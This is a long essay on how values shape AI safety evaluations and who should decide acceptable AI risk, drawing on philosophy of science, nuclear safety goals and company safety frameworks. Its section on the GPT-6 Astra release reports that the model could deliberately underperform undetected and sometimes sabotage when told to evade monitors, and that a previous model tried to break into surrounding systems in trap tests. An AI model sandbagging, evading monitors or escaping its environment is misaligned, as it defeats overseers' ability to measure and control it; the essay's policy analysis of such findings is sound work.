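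The acceptable risk depends on whose benefits and losses the decision-maker counts. Suppose a company would get the whole benefit of a release but pay only a tenth of the loss, because most victims could never successfully sue it. If the full loss is 999 times the benefit, the company's share is about 100 times the benefit. The company's risk threshold is then about 1%, while the threshold for society as a whole is 0.1%. At a measured risk of 0.5%, the release has a positive expected value for the company but a negative one for society as a whole.

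### Reporting the probability instead

The value-free ideal holds that scientists should keep moral and political values out of their assessment of evidence. One way to defend it against Rudner is to deny his first step, that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists should instead report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do.

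His best argument is that the same finding can be used in many decisions. Suppose tests make it equally probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus and that a batch of roller-skate bearings is sound. A manufacturer might reasonably sell the bearings and throw away the vaccine. The vaccine might also be good enough for pet monkeys but not for children. The hypothesis that the vaccine contains no live virus doesn't specify who will get it, so a scientist can't work out how serious a mistake would be.

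An AI company might similarly offer one model to a few vetted researchers, to every paying customer, or as a free download that it can never withdraw. Calling the model "safe" would treat these as one decision. If evaluators reported a probability and explained how they got it, someone could apply a different threshold to each decision. Jeffrey's advice is clearly better here than giving the model a pass or a fail.

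Rudner had already answered this reply by arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.5% has also accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 0.5%. This is less convincing than his main argument, because a weather forecaster can be 30% confident of rain without accepting, as a separate fact, that 30% is the correct figure. But she has to stop gathering data at some point and publish a number, and she should take more care if ships will rely on it when they sail.

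In practice, though, AI evaluators often have no probability to report. They may have a score on a set of tasks, or a few days in which nothing alarming happened. Turning either into a probability of catastrophe would require many assumptions about who will use the model and for what. Jeffrey didn't claim his position was fully satisfactory, and he noted that the leading statisticians of his day thought there was often no reasonable basis for assigning probabilities to hypotheses.

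Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that values can also affect the evidence before anyone calculates a probability. One of her examples was research on dioxin, a toxic by-product of some industrial processes. Pathologists examined liver slides from the same rats in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The 1990 review found the fewest, and the paper industry, which discharged dioxin, had commissioned it.

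A pathologist has to classify a borderline slide as either cancer or harmless. Calling it cancer may help bring about expensive rules that protect nobody, but calling it harmless may mean people go on drinking contaminated water. A reader who sees only the totals can't tell that she made a choice.

In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argues that scientists may use values to decide how much evidence to demand, but not as a substitute for evidence. For example, a pathologist may ask for strong proof before she calls a slide harmless because a mistake could kill people, but she may not call it harmless because she wants a factory to stay open.

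Douglas shows that the number Jeffrey asked for may already depend on someone's values, but that doesn't mean they have to be the scientist's own. The pathologist could publish two totals, one counting every borderline slide as cancer and one counting none of them, and let the regulator choose between them. This works well for one disputed choice, but a long evaluation may involve hundreds, and no regulator could sort through every combination.

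Gregor Betz's *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) makes the more general argument that scientists can avoid value judgments by hedging a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. Betz pointed to climate science, where the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its authors guidance on how to express uncertainty. In AI safety, an evaluator takes a serious risk of being wrong if she writes that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, but almost none if she writes that her team spent four days on a specified set of tasks and saw no useful help.

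Betz is right that careful hedging can make error so unlikely that the ethical risk is negligible. But an official who wants to know whether a model is dangerous learns much less from a hedged finding, which only describes what the team did in four days. Someone also has to choose which hedged findings go in the summary. "We found no useful help" and "We could not rule out useful help" may both be true of the same test, and a company's press office would much prefer the first.

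Hedging also doesn't settle which questions to investigate. Defenders of the value-free ideal usually accept that values may guide this choice, and say that the choice comes before the science. That is reasonable when other laboratories are free to study whatever the first one neglected. But when a company gives only a few evaluators access to a model before its release, a harm that none of them looked for may stay unexamined until the public has the model.

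### Choices inside an AI evaluation

Every evaluator must choose which harms to look for. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, its policy for dangerous capabilities, tracked three areas closely: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion this way and left it to other policies, such as its rules for users. The framework was meant for severe harms, which OpenAI defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

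A company has good reasons to concentrate on catastrophes, since it can't test for everything and some of them would be irreversible. But someone who worries most about damage to elections, or about many small injustices to poor families, could read a perfect set of results in all three areas and learn little about those risks. In *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (2023), Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued that no group of experts, least of all technologists alone, should decide which risks and harms matter. They also wanted safety research to consider both the model and the institutions and people around it.

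Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024), in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, makes a related complaint about "subpolitics", the sociologist Ulrich Beck's term for politics inside a small part of society. He argues that data scientists and standards bodies settle value-laden disputes by their own methods, among people with similar qualifications who compete for similar jobs. One result, in his view, is that they ask how to make a system fair or transparent but rarely ask whether to use AI at all in, say, child protection. He is right that an accuracy test can't answer that question. The test is still useful, because people deciding whether to use the system will want to know how often it is wrong.

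A second choice is how hard evaluators should try to draw out a model's abilities, which they do by rewriting prompts, giving it tools and letting it try again. METR's 2024 report on OpenAI's o1-preview described large improvements after its researchers adapted the software through which the model acted. METR also said that it couldn't confidently put an upper limit on what the model could do. An amateur would probably get less out of a model than METR did, and a government laboratory with six months would probably get more. How much effort is enough therefore depends partly on which attackers the public most needs protection from. In practice, effort may be limited by the time available. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

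Evaluators also need something to compare the model with. OpenAI's *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation* (2024) compared people who had GPT-4 and the internet with people who had only the internet. That is a sensible way to measure what GPT-4 adds to a search engine. A company might prefer to compare its new model with competitors' models, which usually makes the added danger look smaller.

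In 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable 5 model days after launch. Anthropic denied that the technique that had alarmed officials was dangerous and said rival models could do the same. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* complained that there was "no neutral way to settle" whether the model was too dangerous to sell. Better tests might have settled what Fable 5 and its rivals could do, but not whether a danger becomes acceptable because other companies already sell models that pose it. If five companies release models one after another and each adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of a disaster, each can truthfully call its own contribution small, while the public bears about half a percentage point of added risk in total.

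The 2024 GPT-4 study also shows how much can depend on the standard of proof. Its 100 participants, half of them biology experts and half students, worked on tasks involved in making a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale. OpenAI called this at most a mild improvement and said it was not statistically significant. Because the researchers had made several comparisons, they set a stricter threshold for each, a standard precaution against chance results. They acknowledged that the overall gain in accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only thing they tested.

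Requiring stronger evidence before reporting a danger reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real one. Researchers usually worry more about false alarms, because a false discovery wastes other people's time. It's much less obvious that someone testing whether an AI model could help make biological weapons should have the same priorities. Rudner made the general point about the usual 5% significance level, quoting a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about such levels.

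Anthropic resolved a similar doubt the other way in May 2025. In a trial about acquiring biological weapons, people who had its Claude Opus 4 model scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic applied stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its danger threshold, though it had not established that it had. The two companies were testing different models and making different decisions, so the contrast doesn't show that either was wrong. It does show that when the evidence is uncertain, companies can take opposite actions depending on whether they require evidence of danger or evidence of safety.

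Finally, evaluators have to stop testing at some point, as SecureBio did after its four business days with OpenAI's Astra model. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that it is hard to say at any given time whether evaluations are sufficient, and that the model's power, its uses and who has access to it all matter. The third and fourth steps of Rudner's argument are about this question of sufficiency. More time wouldn't remove the problem, since wider tests bring other difficulties. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that moving from one model to a whole system and then to many agents adds sources of variation to the result.

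These choices do not make AI evaluation a matter of opinion. If a bug in the test software stops a model from running, the model's low score is wrong. The choices may also make no difference. Suppose every reasonable way of running a test gives a probability of harm between 0.001% and 0.01%, and nobody defends a threshold below 0.1%. Evaluators with different values would then all report a risk low enough for release. The choices matter when the range of results overlaps the range of thresholds that people defend, which is also when a company would gain most from a friendly interpretation.

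### Freedman and Scholl on separating facts from politics

Two writers argued about this division of labour in Transformer in 2026, after the Supreme Court ruled that the president may dismiss the heads of independent federal agencies at will. In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one*, Andrew Freedman concluded that it was pointless to keep trying to shield regulators from politics, and wrote, "Insulate the facts instead." Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organisations. California law also uses that term, for private bodies that assess AI systems for safety and risk.

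He would have these organisations and CAISI, the federal testing centre, measure what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are. Congress or a rule-making agency would set the risk thresholds, and elected and accountable institutions would keep what he calls the "coercive choices", such as whether to fine a company or halt a system. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the result as three separate entities, one to build the system, one to test it and one to set the standard.

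Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, called this insulation "fanciful". He pointed out that vaccines are safe, but that this has not protected them from politics. He also expected AI companies to choose quick, cheap verifiers, and compared this to banks shopping for credit ratings before 2008.

The threshold formula supports Freedman's main idea. Evaluators can help to estimate *p*, but they can't learn how much worse *L* is than *B* by measuring a model, and he is right to leave that judgment to people voters can remove. An evaluator who announced that a model was "safe enough" would be making a choice that belongs to the public.

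But Freedman draws the line between fact and value in the wrong place. His list of CAISI's scientific tasks includes deciding how risk should be measured and "how much weight the evidence can bear". Measuring risk involves choices such as the baseline for comparison, and Rudner thought that whether evidence is sufficient depends on how serious a mistake would be. Freedman also wants verification organisations to compete at finding safeguards that are "both effective and affordable". Engineers can estimate what a safeguard costs and how much risk it removes, but whether it is affordable depends on how much safety is worth.

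Scholl's objections mostly don't address whether safety findings depend on values. His vaccine example shows that politicians can ignore or attack a finding, but not that the finding depended on anyone's values. The word "safe" is a better example of how values enter. Even a very good vaccine can have rare side effects, so people who call it safe are combining a measured rate with a judgement that the protection is worth the risk. His comparison with rating agencies is a serious warning that *p* may come out too low. If an auditor who depends on a company's business reports 0.05% when an honest estimate would be 0.5%, the model will pass a threshold of 0.1%, even if Congress chose that threshold wisely. This is a reason to change how auditors get their work. An auditor with no stake in the result would not have this problem, but would still have to decide how much evidence to demand.

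Scholl considers one such change, assigning auditors at random, but rejects it because it would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the science. The Gujarat experiment gives some reason to doubt this objection, since bonuses for accuracy could replace competition for customers, although accuracy is harder to check in AI.

Legislators could fix much of Freedman's plan by deciding more than the threshold. Suppose Congress says that a model may cause serious harm in no more than one in 1,000 uses, but doesn't specify how confident the verifier must be. One verifier requires 95% confidence, which takes about 3,000 test runs without serious harm. Another requires 99%, which takes about 4,600. A model exactly at the legal limit would pass the shorter test 5% of the time and the longer one 1% of the time. Both verifiers could be honest and competent, but the first would be cheaper,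 and a company free to choose would probably hire it. Congress could prevent this by fixing the confidence level in the law, along with the harms to test for and the baseline. It couldn't foresee every choice, so verifiers would also need to publish their own and show how much the result changes when they choose differently.

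## Who has decided how much risk is acceptable?

Congress could limit an AI model to one serious harm in 1,000 uses, but it would need a reason to choose 1,000 rather than a million. Nuclear regulators have struggled with this kind of choice for decades. They could estimate small risks, but they couldn't use those estimates alone to decide which risks people should have to live with. Researchers tried to answer that question by studying the risks people already took, and later by asking them.

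### Watching what people do, or asking them

In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr assumed that society had found by trial and error an acceptable balance between the benefits of technology and accidental deaths. If so, an analyst could work out what risks people accept from accident statistics, without asking anyone. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour revealed preferences.

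Starr compared deaths per hour of exposure to activities such as driving, flying and hunting with a rough estimate of each activity's benefit. He concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from involuntary ones with the same benefit. He also estimated that acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

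A programmer who lets an AI agent run on her own computer has chosen the risk, unlike a patient in a hospital that a criminal attacks with the same agent. If Starr's ratio of 1,000 were right, a risk limit that suited the programmer would be 1,000 times too lenient for the patient.

But past behaviour only shows acceptance if people knew about a risk and could have avoided it. Many workers breathed asbestos for years before they learned that it could kill them, and a miner may have had no other job to go to.

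Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, instead studied expressed preferences, or what people say they want. They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and how much risk would be acceptable from each. The participants generally thought current risks were too high, which counts against Starr's assumption that society had already reached an acceptable balance.

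The participants also rated qualities of each risk, such as whether people could control it and how much they dreaded it. These ratings helped predict how much risk people would accept for a given benefit. Slovic later found, in *Perception of Risk* (1987), that dread went together with a lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits.

Some of these reactions may be mistakes. A society that spends far more to prevent a death from radiation than a death on the road will probably save fewer lives than it could. But a person can know both death rates and still object more to a risk that a company imposes on her for other people's benefit. An expert can't correct that objection with better statistics, so two technologies with the same death rate may not be equally acceptable.

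Asking people has weaknesses too. People can tell a researcher that cars should be ten times safer without having to pay for a safer car. The League's members were also a small and unrepresentative group. Their answers are evidence that people care about other things besides death rates, but weaker evidence of how much risk Americans would accept.

### The American nuclear safety goals

After the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided to say publicly how safe a reactor should be. It held workshops, invited comments on a draft, tried out the proposed goals for two years, and adopted them in 1986. The NRC set two numerical objectives for people living near a plant:

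- An average person's risk of dying promptly from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
- The risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

About five in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the first objective came to about one in 2 million. About one in 500 died of cancer, so the second objective came to about one in 500,000.

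The NRC could look up the accident and cancer rates, but it had to choose the 0.1% figure itself. Many industry commenters thought 1% was more appropriate, which would have allowed ten times the risk, but the NRC kept 0.1%. Its commissioners had a public mandate to make that choice because the president had nominated them and the Senate had confirmed them.

They also chose to count deaths. The Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011 drove more than 150,000 people from their homes, but nobody died of acute radiation sickness. An accident like that would barely count against the first objective, although most people would consider it a disaster.

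The safety goals weren't a regulation, so missing them wasn't in itself a breach of the law. But they influenced the guidelines the NRC uses to analyse whether new safety requirements are worth imposing on existing plants.

### Britain's limits on tolerable risk

Britain gave the public a more explicit role. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield finished a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station in Suffolk. He wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk", and that people had too little information to understand how the government regulated nuclear safety. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive, which licensed reactors, publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond.

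The agency's answer was the Health and Safety Executive's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992. A minister told the House of Lords that the document was a contribution to public discussion, according to Hansard (1988), the record of parliamentary debates. The revised version used four levels of annual risk for an individual:

| Annual risk of death | What it was for | Grounds for choosing it |
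|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that workers should face | About the most that large groups of British workers ordinarily accepted |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should face from a large industrial plant | A tenth of the workers' limit, and about the risk of dying in traffic |
| 1 in 100,000 | A benchmark for new nuclear power stations | The findings of a later public inquiry, and what a new station could achieve |
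| 1 in 1 million | A broadly acceptable risk | About the risk of electrocution at home |

The agency distinguished a tolerable risk, which people live with for some benefit while expecting others to keep reducing it, from an acceptable one, which they take more or less as it is. A plant that exposed its neighbours to a risk of one in 50,000 was below the general limit, but its operator still had to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", taking into account the cost of further reductions.

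The workers' limit used Starr's method and had the same weakness, because it treated the risks that miners and roofers already ran as evidence of what workers accept. The agency relied more on judgement to set the public's limit, which it thought should clearly be at least ten times stricter than the workers'. Starr's ratio of 1,000 would have put the public's limit at one in a million.

Public scrutiny did change one of the numbers. The agency published the comments it received, and Michael Barnes examined the document at an inquiry into another proposed station, at Hinkley Point. He wanted a limit of one in 100,000 for the public. The agency kept its general limit of one in 10,000 but adopted his figure for new nuclear stations. It rejected his proposal that the average risk to a plant's workers should be at most one in 5,000, because an operator could lower the average by including office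 staff, without making anyone safer.

Officials still drafted the figures, and people who send comments to a safety agency aren't typical of the public. But citizens could see the numbers and the reasons for them before an inquiry tested them. The Health and Safety Executive also said weighing the benefits of nuclear power against its risks was a job for Parliament and the public.

### The AI companies' own frameworks

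The largest AI companies set out their voluntary if-then commitments in safety frameworks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model can reach a High or Critical level of ability in any of the three areas the company tracks, such as cybersecurity. A High model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical model might open an unprecedented one. OpenAI may release a High model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs such safeguards even during development.

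OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't say what probability of severe harm would count as sufficiently small. The AI Lab Watch post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that without a stated level of assurance, the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A number would be hard to defend because nobody can estimate these risks well. But without one, outsiders can check whether OpenAI added safeguards but not whether it made the risk as low as it promised.

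OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's top leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The group may ask outside experts for an opinion but doesn't have to.

Other companies have also kept this decision in-house. In a 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, Anthropic promised to keep catastrophic risks "below acceptable levels", and it decided what was acceptable. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a corporate governance body had to judge a dangerous model's safety case adequate before the model's general release.

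OpenAI's framework also allows the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the competitor. This makes some sense, because withholding a model protects few people if criminals can already get an equally dangerous one. British nuclear regulators, by contrast, also considered the combined risk from all the reactors in a programme.

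Governments have begun to influence these frameworks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a California transparency law. The new framework covers harmful manipulation, a risk that the EU code requires companies to assess. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework a year earlier, so public rules led it to cover a related risk again.

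The EU code, published in July 2025, lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable. A company that signs it must explain and justify how it will decide whether each serious risk is acceptable, usually by defining measurable tiers of danger, and may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. The California law requires large developers to publish their frameworks and defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. This threshold is much lower than the one in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but legislators set no limit on how likely a catastrophe may be.

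### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra shows how a company applies its framework. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August it was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

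OpenAI paused some training on Astra for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, then continued smaller projects under stricter controls. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place. OpenAI had written the rule, and it alone judged whether it was following it. It could fairly argue that it had held back the most dangerous work until it was ready, and that "cannot rule out" did not yet mean Critical.

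OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) describes the evidence for the Critical classification. Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known security flaws. Because the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's previous model and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system.

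Classifying Astra from these measurements took some judgement. A model is Critical if it can attack "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. OpenAI made the cautious choice and decided that success against a few systems was enough, which meant more work and delay for the company.

OpenAI then tested the safeguards with a set of attempts to trick Astra into helping with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for the previous model. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would get help at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, the test requests were unusually hard, and OpenAI has other systems that block misuse and suspend accounts, so the calculation shows only that a high refusal rate isn't enough to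 estimate how likely a serious attack is.

OpenAI tested whether Astra might cause harm without a malicious user by setting traps based on the Hugging Face attack. The previous model, with its normal safeguards off, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to its safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), cautioning that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

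OpenAI also found, but had not solved, a problem with monitoring the reasoning that Astra writes out before acting. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed this on 3 September, the day of the release, but did not estimate the remaining chance of severe harm.

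On 1 September OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Most of Astra's abilities would be widely available, but its advanced cybersecurity abilities would go only to a small group of testers at first, and later to other people defending computer systems, through an OpenAI access programme. OpenAI also accepted that its monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

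| Question about Astra | How OpenAI reached an answer | Who answered it |
|---|---|---|
| Can it find and exploit unknown flaws? | Measurement | OpenAI's evaluators and the experts who led some trials |
| Does that make it Critical? | Measurement, plus judgement about the company's own definition | OpenAI |
| How often does it refuse harmful requests? | Measurement | OpenAI's evaluators |
| Is the remaining risk small enough for release? | A choice about acceptable risk | OpenAI's leadership, under its framework |
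| Who gets the strongest abilities first? | A choice about who benefits and who bears the risk | OpenAI |

OpenAI had good reasons for a limited release. Defenders can use Astra to find flaws before criminals do, and OpenAI was reporting the two flaws Astra had found so that others could fix them. A regulator might have made the same decision. But the hospitals and utilities that attackers might target had no say in how much risk they should bear. OpenAI had promised to let government agencies and safety organisations test Astra, but did not need their approval to release it.

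### Proposals for a number

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended that companies state how much risk they would accept and use this to decide which AI abilities should trigger safeguards. They thought estimates of AI risk were not yet reliable enough to be the only basis for deciding whether to release a model. Under their proposal, a company that called a risk small enough would at least have to say what level it meant.

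In another proposal, from 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students suggested that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that humans lose control of an extremely powerful AI. It is named after the physicist Arthur Compton. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton had decided to stop the first atomic bomb project if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million. In her account, he chose this limit for everyone on Earth without asking them. Physicists who had worked on the bomb calculation disputed the story and said they had thought the disaster impossible. A Compton constant would be useful if anyone could calculate it reliably, but it wouldn't settle what probability is acceptable.

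Copying the nuclear limits wouldn't settle the question either, because a limit on each person's risk treats many separate accidents and one global catastrophe alike. If AI caused separate accidents, a one-in-a-million annual risk of death for each person would mean about 8,000 deaths a year in a population of 8 billion. A one-in-a-million annual chance of AI killing everyone at once carries the same individual risk and the same expected number of deaths. Many people would consider it much worse, because nobody would survive and no later generations would be born. British regulators set separate limits for large accidents partly because individual risk doesn't account for all the harm a disaster does.

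Surveys about AI have mostly asked people for their opinions rather than how much risk they would accept. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. This suggests that most Americans want more assurance than the companies now offer, but it doesn't show how much more.

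Researchers could get closer to a figure for acceptable risk with the 1978 method, by describing an AI system's benefits to participants and asking how many times safer it would have to be to be acceptable. Participants would first need to know how dangerous the system is now, but nobody has a reliable estimate for the worst harms.

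## Does knowing more give anyone the right to decide?

Nobody can reliably estimate the worst harms AI might do, which can seem a reason to leave decisions about its release to the people who understand it best. Even David Estlund, a philosopher who opposes rule by experts, grants in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009) that a vote would be a stupid way to make a life-and-death medical decision.

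Suppose a country creates a panel of nine AI safety experts who can forbid the release of any model. They take no money from AI companies, and everyone agrees they are good at their jobs. Does their knowledge give them the right to decide for everyone else?

### The case for expert rule

The political scientist Robert Dahl spent much of his career defending democracy, but he took care to state the opposing case fairly. *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985), a lecture on nuclear weapons, describes guardianship, or rule by an elite with unusual knowledge of what is good for the public and how to achieve it, and the virtue to pursue it reliably. Plato and Confucius both defended versions of the idea. Dahl added that brutal regimes' abuse of the idea doesn't refute it, because democratic ideals would fail the same test.

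Dahl thought nuclear weapons made the best case for guardians, because few policies are as complex and none could harm more people. As early as 1953, in an essay quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2016), he wrote that democratic processes "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy". People who fear an AI catastrophe could say much the same about AI. But technical skill alone would not qualify the nine experts as guardians. They would also have to know how to weigh new medicines against a risk to strangers, and to care more about the public than about their own careers or causes.

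The legal philosopher Joseph Raz had a more modest theory, the service conception of authority, which he revised in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). Roughly, someone has authority over you if you would do better at what you already have reason to do by following her instructions than by relying on your own judgement. Raz made an exception for matters where it is more important to decide for yourself than to decide well, such as whom to marry.

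Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, gives the example of a passenger who has a heart attack on a plane. A doctor on board can't treat him but can tell you what to do. You have a duty to help save his life, and obeying the doctor is the best way to do it, so you should do what she says because she says it.

On Raz's view, the AI panel's authority would vary from person to person. A hospital's IT manager who wants to protect patients but knows little about AI agents might have to follow the panel's security instructions, while a researcher who knows more about those agents than the panel does would not. That is an odd result for a body whose rules are meant to bind everyone, and *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's test doesn't capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. For example, an elected parliament may have the right to set a speed limit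 even if a traffic engineer would have chosen a better one.

Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) argues that citizens have a right to competent government, at least when a decision is important and the state will impose it by force. Brennan compares this to a defendant's right not to be forced to accept a verdict from jurors who ignored the evidence and convicted him on a whim. He believes many voters fall short of this standard of competence, and one of his proposals is a council of knowledgeable citizens who could veto laws but not pass them.

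A panel with the power to block AI releases would resemble Brennan's council. His principle also counts against the present arrangement, in which companies approve their own models. If a company's executives approved a dangerous model without understanding the tests, or to beat a competitor, the people at risk could complain of incompetence or bad faith, whether or not they had elected anyone.

### Are there moral experts?

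Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, sets out the traditional argument for rule by those who know best, which philosophers call epistocracy:

1. Political questions have true and false answers.
2. Only a small elite knows the true ones.
3. If there are true answers, the people who know them should rule.
4. So the elite should rule.

The first premise is hard to reject, because if no political decision were better than any other, it would make little sense to criticise a politician for making a bad one.

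Dahl objected to the second premise. His five moral questions about nuclear weapons included whether it was permissible to risk a nuclear war in order to deter one, what targets a country might attack, and when it should surrender. He pointed out that the acceptability of a risk depends partly on whether someone would rather pursue the best outcome or avoid the worst. An expert on missiles has no special knowledge of which to prefer. Dahl even suspected that specialised training could dull a person's moral sense.

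Some people may still be better than others at moral reasoning. Holst and Molander, in *Public deliberation and the fact of expertise*, quote the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that someone who knows the relevant concepts and has plenty of time to think will reach a sound conclusion more often than someone without that knowledge or time. They point out that reasoning better doesn't make someone a better person or give anyone else a lower moral status.

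Singer's argument is a good reason to put a moral philosopher on the AI panel. The philosopher might notice, for instance, that a release policy counts harms to customers but not to people abroad. The argument is a much weaker reason to give the philosopher the deciding vote, because equally well-trained philosophers disagree about whether a benefit to many people can justify imposing a grave risk on a few.

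### What makes you boss?

Estlund accepts that political questions can have correct answers and that some people know them better than others, but he denies that knowing better gives those people the right to rule. He called that inference the expert/boss fallacy in a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, who wanted economists to have more influence over policy. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asked in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006). A doctor may know exactly which operation you need, but her right to perform it comes mainly from your consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so political authority needs some other basis.

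Estlund's argument against using expertise as that basis has three steps:

1. A claim to know best justifies power over people only if every reasonable point of view could accept it.
2. Whoever the supposed experts are, some reasonable people will doubt that they know best.
3. So nobody's claim to know best justifies power over everyone.

Estlund defends the first step with an example from religion. Suppose Catholics are right about God and about what the law should be. If being right were enough, they would be entitled to rule over everyone else, including people who sincerely think they are wrong. Few people accept that conclusion, and Estlund sees no reason to accept it for economists either.

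The argument also applies to AI safety experts. A reasonable person could admire their tests but doubt their judgement about which risks are worth taking, because many of these experts have worked for the same few companies or share the same fears about the future. Estlund raised a similar worry about educated voters. Even after researchers adjust for race, class, gender and religion, education may correlate with some other trait that distorts people's moral judgement.

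Caplan replied in *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities boss people around too. Voters who demand a tariff make other people pay more for imports, and economists who block it protect those consumers. In another 2006 post there, he argued that "because I know best" is a better reason for having power than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test of acceptability comes close to assuming that democracy is right.

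Caplan is right that majority rule needs a justification too. Estlund's answer is that a democratic procedure can have authority if it tends to make better decisions than chance and people of every reasonable point of view can recognise this. He compares it to a jury trial, after which, if the trial was fair, the jailer has a duty to hold a convicted person even though juries sometimes make mistakes. If the jury acquits, a vigilante who punishes the defendant acts wrongly, even if the defendant was guilty. The jury would lose this authority if it decided by tossing a coin. Accuracy is therefore important, but being more accurate than the jury doesn't by itself entitle someone to overrule its verdict.

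Estlund has a harder time saying who counts as reasonable. He excludes people who are crazy or vicious, and admits that the boundary needs more work. If he also excludes anyone who ignores overwhelming evidence, every reasonable person may have to accept what the AI panel says about how often a model fails. His argument would still protect people who accept the failure rate but disagree about whether it is too high.

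Brennan instead replies that his principle doesn't make experts anyone's boss. It only takes power away from people who use it incompetently, much as a rule against operating while drunk doesn't appoint anyone as a surgeon. This defends the principle better than it defends a veto. If the AI panel blocks a model that would have led to a new cancer drug, patients who needed the drug go without it. The panel has then exercised power over those patients, and still needs to justify its right to do so.

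### Finding the right expert

Viehoff reaches a conclusion close to Estlund's without relying on what reasonable people could accept. He starts from Raz's idea that authority must help those who obey it, and argues that an expert can't help people who can't tell who the expert is.

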